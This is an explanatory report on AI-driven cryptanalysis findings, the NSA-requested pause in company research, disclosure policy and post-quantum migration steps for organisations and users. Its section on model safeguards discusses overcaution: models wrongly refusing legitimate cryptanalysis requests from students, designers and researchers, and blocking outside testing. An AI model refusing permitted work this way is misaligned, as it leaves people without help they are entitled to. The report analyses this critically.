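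The companies cited Goldwasser's article in their joint statement and repeated her point that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries. They also stressed the need to move "responsibly and quickly". They did not mention that they had already paused much of their own research. Reuters, in a report carried by Geo News, saw a hint of behind-the-scenes tension in the statement.

Soghoian wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, because he fears that silence will lead to panicked upgrades. He also wants NIST to speak for the government instead of the NSA, which many cryptographers distrust.

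The NSA is badly placed to tell the world to change its algorithms without explaining why, because it has secretly weakened a cryptographic standard before. *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022) examines the best-known case, which involved a NIST standard for generating the random numbers that cryptography needs. In 2013, Edward Snowden disclosed that the NSA had subverted this standard so that it could easily decrypt supposedly secure communications. The disclosure strengthened the desire of some governments and companies to develop their own standards.

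The same case complicates Soghoian's proposal, because the standard that the NSA subverted was NIST's. If NIST merely passed on the NSA's conclusions, its statements would deserve little more trust than the NSA's. NIST would need to do its own analysis and let outsiders examine as much of that analysis as possible.

Briefing more people also makes a leak more likely. CIRG's work in November suggests a compromise: outside experts could see a finding early, then publish their own assessment of the resources an attack would need and its consequences. If the weakness were still secret, they could name the algorithm and give a rough estimate of those resources without describing the method. Even that would help attackers by showing them which algorithm to study.

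The value of keeping the name secret depends on what attackers already believe. Public speculation has settled on 256-bit elliptic curves. Secrecy protects very little if that speculation is right, and it leaves defenders working on the wrong problem if the speculation is wrong. Soghoian's case is therefore strong for releasing the name and an approximate cost, but much weaker for releasing anything about how the attack works.

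### The NSA's request and its proposed rules

Reuters reported on 6 December, citing two anonymous sources, that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI cryptography research at the NSA's request. Soghoian says the NSA "shut down" the work, which is a stronger claim than Reuters' because a company can, at least in principle, refuse a request.

According to the same sources, the rules that the NSA is considering would require companies to limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms, in addition to the security clearances and first look at significant findings. The NSA has shared the proposals with the companies. Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. The NSA, Anthropic and Google did not respond to Reuters' questions, and OpenAI pointed to the joint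 statement.

The government often requires security clearances for company employees who work on its secret projects, but it has rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science. Reuters calls a clearance requirement the most stringent US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption programs. American AI companies employ many foreign experts, who would need exemptions or have to leave the research to American colleagues. One source said that some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

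On a podcast broadcast on 6 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called cryptography a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to claim decisions about "who sees what when". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, also thinks the government is best equipped to make them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, quotes an Axios report that intelligence officials fear China could steal the companies' work. A pause reduces that risk because nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been developed.

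But anyone who stole the model could use it to find the attack again, and the companies are still training better models. Mowshowitz expects the pause to gain between a few months and a year or two. In the meantime, defenders won't learn what is about to break, and undiscovered weaknesses will accumulate, which someone may find quickly when the work resumes.

Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign companies will do the research that American ones can't. In *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Castro (2026) warns that limiting researchers' ability to find vulnerabilities could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed.

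The strength of this objection depends on how far behind the competitors are. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had cost Anthropic nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, a Chinese company could reach the point where Anthropic stopped within about

90 − 60 = 30 days.

Mowshowitz quotes the investor Nic Carter, who expects a lag of six to nine months, but his own guess is closer to 12. All of these estimates are of general ability, and a foreign group would also have to decide to look for weaknesses and know how to do it. A pause of a few weeks while the government and the companies agree on rules seems defensible under any of these estimates, but an indefinite pause doesn't unless someone can show that other countries are much further behind than the estimates suggest.

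### How the US government weighs secrecy against repair

The NSA both breaks codes and protects US government systems, so a newly found weakness is useful for its first job but a danger to its second. The US government's procedure for such conflicts is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, where "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies.

Under rules the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of a weakness unknown to the public submits it for review with a recommendation to reveal it or keep it secret. Officials from the intelligence agencies and departments such as Homeland Security, Commerce and the Treasury then consider the case. They look at how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do and whether anyone can repair it. They weigh these factors against the flaw's value for spying or law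 enforcement. They try to reach agreement and vote if they can't. If they decide to keep a weakness secret, they review the decision every year.

The process suits a bug in one company's software, because revealing the bug to that company usually leads to a repair. It works poorly for a mathematical weakness, because there is no single company to tell and the weakness stays dangerous for years after the government reveals it, until users have replaced the algorithm. The government also can't decide on its own to keep a weakness secret when two private companies already know about it.

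Soghoian considers this process biased. The NSA takes part in the decisions and also runs the process's secretariat. Seeing companies' findings first would add to its influence, since the agency with the most to gain from secrecy would learn of each weakness before the people who could replace the algorithm. This would hardly matter if the NSA had to pass findings on within a week, but without a time limit, coordinated disclosure would depend on the agency's goodwill. The NSA did warn the public in December, and Axios reported that the warning came sooner than the companies expected. It isn't publicly known whether the December findings went through the process.

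### Safeguards in the models

Anthropic and OpenAI said they were strengthening safeguards on their commercial and internal models to keep the models from helping develop new attacks on "widely used cryptography". They gave no details of what the models will refuse. The aim is reasonable, because anyone with a subscription might otherwise try to repeat the companies' findings.

The wording seems to allow work on candidates and abandoned algorithms, which nobody relies on. But this work is hard to separate from attacks on algorithms in use, because the same mathematics often applies to both. Altman made a similar point on the podcast, saying that designers of a new algorithm have to look for attacks on it, and that those attacks can probably be applied to older algorithms in many ways. A model that refuses to discuss attacks on old algorithms will therefore be less useful for testing their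 replacements.

Attackers are also likely to be a small minority of the people who ask about cryptography, which makes mistakes expensive. Imagine that a company receives 10,000 requests for help with cryptanalysis, and that ten come from attackers. A safeguard that stops 90% of the attackers and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else would block

10 × 0.9 = 9 attackers and 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500 legitimate requests.

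These rates are invented. A company might accept such a trade-off if one successful attack could expose millions of people, but the 500 would still include students, designers and people checking someone else's claim.

Even before December, safeguards had prevented Fluri and colleagues from testing GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, so the public has no comparable measurement of how good those models are at cryptanalysis. Much of the year's useful outside work also relied on commercial models. Saarinen used two of them to show that the June attack on HAWK did not work, and Luo used a third to find a real attack. The new safeguards might still permit both projects, because HAWK was never in wide use. But an outsider who wanted to check the December findings would be asking for the help that the companies intend to refuse. The joint statement mentions no exception for academics or maintainers of cryptographic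 libraries.

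## Replacing algorithms already in use

Outsiders can't check the December findings, but they can follow the accompanying advice to move to NIST's post-quantum standards. The work is much the same whether the danger is a mathematical weakness or a quantum computer. An organisation lists the algorithms it uses, decides which systems matter most, changes the key exchange, then the signatures, and finally switches off the old algorithms. Changing the key exchange sometimes takes only a software update, but changing the signatures and removing the old algorithms can take a large organisation years.

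### Finding every algorithm and key

*Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) lists six actions from the NSA's advisory. The first step is to inventory the algorithms each system uses. Others include moving web services to TLS 1.3, the current version of the protocol that secures web connections, and deciding what to do about equipment that nobody can upgrade.

The inventory is hard to compile because cryptography is also used in backups, remote-access software, door badge readers and the checks a device makes before it installs an update. John Strand, a security consultant whom gHale quotes, would also include the algorithms an organisation used in the past and any past theft of encrypted data, since no upgrade will protect data a thief already has. In a plan published in April, Cloudflare (2026) also told companies to look at their suppliers, since a firm that has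 upgraded everything it owns may still depend on a bank or power company that hasn't.

NIST wants algorithms replaced first in high-risk systems, and which systems those are depends partly on how much time and money an attack takes. Cloudflare reasons that if breaking one key is slow and expensive, attackers will go after the few long-lived keys that give the most access, such as those that sign software. If it is quick, an attacker may prefer to decrypt recorded traffic, because nobody will notice. Cloudflare was writing about quantum computers, but the reasoning applies to any attack that has to be repeated for each key.

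### Mosca's rule

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo in Canada, devised a simple test of whether an organisation can afford to wait. Let x be the number of years its data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until someone can break the old algorithm. If

x + y > z,

the organisation should act now, because some of what it sends before it finishes will become readable too soon.

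If a clinic must keep its records secret for 10 years and needs 3 years to replace its key exchange, the old algorithm has to stay secure for 10 + 3 = 13 years.

| Years until the break | Shortfall or slack | What happens if the clinic starts today |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 years short | The break comes before the clinic finishes, so attackers can read new messages as well as recorded ones |
| 5 | 8 years short | All messages from the three years of migration become readable, the last of them 8 years too soon |
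| 12 | 1 year short | Only messages from the final year become readable too soon, by a year at most |
| 15 | 2 years to spare | No message from the migration becomes readable too soon |
| 20 | 7 years to spare | The same, even if the clinic had waited 7 years to start |

The clinic can't do much about x or z, but it can shorten y.

Nobody knows z. Most people used to base it on a guess about when quantum computers would arrive, typically 2035 or later. In April, Cloudflare reported two advances that had brought the likely date much closer, and added that an IBM executive could not rule out quantum attacks on valuable targets as early as 2029. At the end of 2026, 2035 will be roughly nine years away and 2029 roughly three. Both are less than 13, so the clinic was already late even without taking AI into account.

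AI makes z harder to estimate because a mathematical attack can arrive with no warning, as SIKE's did. A quantum computer is a large machine, and outsiders can follow at least some of the engineering. Suppose the clinic is sure that nobody will build a big enough one for 20 years, and so plans to wait for seven. Now add a 5% chance each year that someone finds a practical attack for ordinary computers. The chance that the old algorithm lasts long enough is

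0.95^20 ≈ 36% if the clinic waits, and 0.95^13 ≈ 51% if it starts today.

With a 1% chance each year, the figures are 82% and 88%. Nobody knows which percentage is right, which is a good reason not to plan around a single date.

### Key exchange comes first

Key exchange is the place to start, as Valsorda recommends, because attackers may later decrypt traffic they record now, and because the software is already widely available. But Cloudflare warns its customers that its support for the new algorithms protects a connection only when the other side supports them too.

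The usual replacement is a hybrid called X25519MLKEM768, which runs two key exchanges side by side. The browser sends a 32-byte value for X25519, a key exchange on a 256-bit elliptic curve, together with a 1,184-byte public key for the middle size of ML-KEM. The server replies with its own 32-byte value and a 1,088-byte message that only the browser can decrypt. Each side then has two shared secrets and combines them into one key. An eavesdropper who learns only one of the secrets can't compute the key.

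The hybrid sends

(32 + 1,184) + (32 + 1,088) = 2,336 bytes,

where X25519 alone needs 64. Two kilobytes is very little beside a typical web page. The bigger nuisance is that the browser's opening message no longer fits in one network packet. When Chrome turned on an early version of this hybrid by default in 2024, some servers and network equipment dropped the connection because their makers had never allowed for an opening message in two pieces.

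A hybrid is meant to protect against an undiscovered weakness in ML-KEM. If Valsorda is right about 256-bit curves, it offers little such protection, because security would depend on ML-KEM alone. A version with the larger curve P-384 exists, but far fewer programs support it. A hybrid also doesn't help if a bug in either half lets an attacker take over the server, and using two algorithms means more code that could contain bugs. Valsorda now thinks the NSA used to oppose hybrids because it wanted to keep things simple.

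Adoption has been fast. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that more than half of the human traffic it handled used post-quantum key exchange. By April 2026 the figure was over 65%, and GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026) puts it at 73% in December. These figures overstate adoption across the internet as a whole because they leave out automated traffic and measure the connection between a visitor and Cloudflare, not the one from Cloudflare to the website's server. They also provide little information about private company networks or factory equipment.

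### Why signatures take longer

A browser identifies a website by its certificate, a file that ties the site's name to its public key. A certificate authority signs the certificate, and the browser comes with a list of authorities it trusts. Someone who can forge one trusted authority's signature can make a convincing certificate for any website, including sites that have never used that authority.

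A partial upgrade protects much less with signatures than with key exchange. A company that upgrades the key exchange on 399 of its 400 systems has protected the traffic of those 399. If it replaces 399 of the 400 signing keys that its computers trust, an attacker can still forge a signature with the last old key, and may get in just as easily as before.

Adding a new signature algorithm also doesn't help while browsers still accept the old one. In a downgrade attack, an attacker poses as a server that supports only the old algorithm, and a browser that still accepts it will connect. Switching the old algorithm off prevents this, but a public website that does so loses visitors whose browsers are too old for the new one. As a partial solution, Cloudflare suggests that a site tell browsers to require post-quantum certificates from then on.

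The organisation then still has to replace passwords and access tokens that passed through the old system, because someone may have recorded them. Cloudflare expects the whole process to take "years, not months".

The size of post-quantum signatures and keys is another obstacle. According to iThome's *Let's Encrypt規畫2027年建立後量子憑證架構*, a signature from the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 2,420 bytes and a public key takes 1,312. A secure connection normally involves several of each, so replacing current signatures with ML-DSA without other changes could push the opening exchange past 10 kilobytes. Tech Times' *Post-Quantum TLS Certificates* (2026) says this would break roughly 5% of connections on real networks.

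The web's solution is a new certificate format, the Merkle Tree Certificate. The certificate authority collects a large batch of certificates and computes a fingerprint of each. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, repeats this with the results until only one fingerprint is left, and signs it. Browsers fetch these signed fingerprints ahead of time. To prove that its certificate is in the batch, a website sends one neighbouring fingerprint for each level of the tree. The browser uses these to recompute the final fingerprint and checks that it matches the signed one.

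Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, estimates that this cuts the authentication data from 7,260 bytes to 736. The first number equals three ML-DSA signatures. The second equals 23 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, and a tree with 23 levels has room for

2^23 = 8,388,608 certificates.

Hardly anyone uses post-quantum signatures on the web yet. The 73% of connections that Cloudflare counts as using post-quantum key exchange still rely on conventional certificates. The chief executive of the security company Artemis told gHale that 95% of the customer certificates it sees use 2,048-bit RSA and none are post-quantum. Artemis's customers may not be typical, but Cloudflare's figures also suggest that post-quantum certificates are rare.

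Some experts would still put signatures first. Cloudflare wrote in April that a data leak is severe but broken authentication is "catastrophic", because a forged key lets an attacker take control of a system. It noted that Google had also prioritised authentication. But an organisation can usually change its key exchange quickly, and every month of delay lets an eavesdropper store more data. It makes sense to change the key exchange now and start on the signatures at the same time, since they will take longest.

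### Stopgaps and deadlines

Many systems can't use ML-DSA yet. As stopgaps, the NSA allows 3,072-bit RSA and P-384, and also 2,048-bit RSA where older equipment needs it. Valsorda recommends the same order of preference. A large enough quantum computer would break all three, so anyone who adopts one will have to change again.

Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) sets the most pressing deadline for website owners. Google plans for Chrome to stop trusting certificate authorities' keys that use the 256-bit curve P-256 from 15 March 2027, 102 days after the announcement. Visitors to a site that depends on such a key will then see a full-page warning. Google also urges sites to stop using P-256 for their own keys, but the March deadline applies only to certificate authorities' keys. Google mentions "emerging attacks" but doesn't describe a weakness in the curve.

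Let's Encrypt's *Cryptographic Algorithm Plans and Recommendations* (2026) shows that its customers should not be affected by the warning, because Let's Encrypt's own keys use P-384 or RSA. It recommends that the software websites use to request certificates default to 384-bit elliptic-curve keys or 3,072-bit RSA keys.

| Date | What should happen | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms | Otto |
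| Early February 2027 | Let's Encrypt aims to offer Merkle Tree Certificates to everyone | Let's Encrypt |
| 15 March 2027 | Chrome stops trusting authorities' P-256 keys | Google |
| End of March 2027 | Cloudflare aims to be ready to issue its own post-quantum certificates | GeekRadar |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI finish moving their own systems, with critical ones done earlier | Anthropic |
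| End of 2027 | Cloudflare finishes its whole migration | GeekRadar |
| 2030 | US federal agencies finish theirs; the deadline used to be 2035 | Otto |
| No date yet | NIST publishes a faster timetable for retiring the older standards | Soghoian |

Several of these dates are targets that depend on other organisations. Let's Encrypt says its date depends on browser makers, among others, and Zorz (2026) reports in *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* that Cloudflare has had to apply to four of the programmes that decide which authorities to trust. The dates also keep changing. In April Cloudflare planned to finish in 2029, but in December Cloudflare (2026) cut two years from that plan, citing research accelerated by AI. NIST's promised timetable could change other organisations' deadlines too, and it matters most to those that must follow NIST's standards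 but have no date of their own.

### Crypto-agility

Organisations that can change algorithms easily, an ability called crypto-agility, will find the next deadline easier to meet. Much of the work is routine engineering. Programmers keep the cryptography in one part of the software, label each stored file with the algorithm that protects it, and set certificates to renew automatically. A consultant quoted by gHale sets the goal of replacing a weak algorithm "in weeks, not years".

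A hybrid keeps a connection secret if one of its algorithms fails, even before anyone knows about the failure. Agility helps only after people learn of a weakness, but it works for signatures and stored files as well as key exchange. It would also help if ML-KEM itself had to be replaced.

Agility costs money long before it brings any benefit. The NSA tells buyers to make sure equipment has spare processing power, memory and capacity for future algorithms, which makes each device more expensive. Software that accepts several algorithms needs more testing, and it gives an attacker more chances to force a connection onto the weakest one. An agile system therefore needs a reliable way to remove algorithms as well as add them. Some of the strongest praise for agility comes from companies that sell tools for it, such as Keyfactor, whose chief security officer told Otto that it was "the priority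 now". The advice is still sound, because the public-key algorithms organisations are installing are much younger than the ones they are removing.

### How fast is too fast

The NSA (2026) warns that delay increases costs, while Soghoian fears the cost of a rushed upgrade. Both can be right because the steps in replacing an algorithm carry very different risks.

Turning on hybrid key exchange in up-to-date software is fairly safe. An engineer can try it on 1% of connections, look for failures and turn it off within minutes. Replacing the keys that a company's computers trust is much riskier. If one server doesn't receive the new key before the old one is removed, it may refuse every connection, including the one an engineer would use to repair it. Keeping the old key for a while reduces this risk but leaves the weakness in place during that time. A team that writes its own version of ML-KEM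 in a hurry could also introduce a flaw far easier to exploit than any mathematical weakness in the old algorithm.

The migration takes people away from other security work. Valsorda wants it to come before all other cryptographic work, but concedes that bugs that let attackers run their own programs on a machine might still matter more. Criminals exploit such bugs every week. An organisation that stopped installing security updates so it could replace its certificates sooner would probably end up less safe.

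Richard Horne, who heads Britain's NCSC, makes a similar distinction. He wants organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complicated technology to speed up, and recommends "a measured approach" for most others. This seems about right. The case for speed is strong for key exchange and the few signing keys that could do the most damage if broken. For an internal system that holds nothing secret and works only on a closed network, six more months of testing is better than a hurried change.

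### Devices, documents and coins

Some equipment can't follow this sequence. Many devices check the signature on each update with a public key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If that signature algorithm becomes weak, an attacker can forge an update and take over the device, and the owner may have no way to install a stronger check. The NSA says such keys may be difficult or impossible to change after purchase, and that buying the wrong equipment now could mean expensive replacements later. A factory that can't replace its old controllers this year can still avoid buying more of them.

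*Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline*, from Help Net Security, describes a workaround that Cloudflare's Sharon Goldberg suggested for equipment that has to stay in use. The owner sends the old device's traffic through a tunnel, a separate connection protected by post-quantum encryption. This hides the traffic from eavesdroppers on the open internet. It doesn't protect traffic between the device and the start of the tunnel, and it won't stop the device from accepting a forged update that arrives outside the tunnel.

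Unlike a website's signature, the signature on a digital contract or land record may be needed as evidence in court in 30 years. Once someone can forge the old signatures, they can backdate a new contract. Archives can guard against this by adding a post-quantum signature and a trusted timestamp to each document while the old signatures are still secure, which shows that the document existed before forgery was possible. One signature can cover millions of documents if the archive combines their fingerprints in a tree, as the new website certificates do. Archives have to do this before the old signatures are broken, because afterwards nobody can tell genuine documents from forgeries.

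Cryptocurrencies may be the hardest case. Bitcoin relies on signatures over a 256-bit curve, though not P-256, and nobody has said publicly whether the December findings affect it. No company can change the algorithm. The people who run Bitcoin's software would have to agree on a new kind of signature, and then each owner would have to move their coins to an address that uses it. Coins whose owners have died or lost their keys can't be moved this way. If the old signatures became forgeable, the people who run the software would have to choose between letting thieves take those coins and freezing them, which would also lock out owners who had been slow to move theirs.

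Some coins are easier targets than others. Many of the earliest have their public keys on permanent display in Bitcoin's public ledger. Many later addresses show only a fingerprint of the key until the owner spends from them. The new signatures would also take up scarce space in the ledger. A signature and public key from the smallest version of ML-DSA come to

2,420 + 1,312 = 3,732 bytes,

about 35 times as much as the pair that a typical Bitcoin payment uses now.

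Small organisations have fewer systems but often have nobody who understands them. Most will depend on their suppliers, which can work well. Cloudflare says it will turn on post-quantum security by default on every plan, at no extra charge. Let's Encrypt (2026) has a contract worth more than €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to develop its free post-quantum certificates. A dentist's office with a hosted website and a cloud email account may need to do almost nothing about either one. Its main risks are likely to be systems that no supplier looks after, such as an old remote-access device or a program written by a former employee. The office should find those systems and ask its other suppliers in writing when they will support the new algorithms. It may want to replace any supplier that can't answer.

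### What an ordinary user can do

Most people can get the new algorithms by installing updates for their phone, computer and browser, and restarting the browser when prompted. A phone or home router that no longer gets updates won't get the new algorithms and has other security problems too, so it's worth replacing when the owner can afford to.

Nothing made public in December is a reason to change every password. People whose messages must stay private for decades can choose a service that already uses post-quantum encryption, such as Signal or iMessage.

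After 15 March, Chrome users may see full-page warnings on sites whose owners missed the deadline. They shouldn't click through to enter a password or card number, because they can't easily tell a careless owner from an impostor. People who hold cryptocurrency should be especially wary of messages urging them to move their coins to a "quantum-safe" wallet, because a thief can use such a message to trick them into handing over their keys without having to break the elliptic-curve cryptography.
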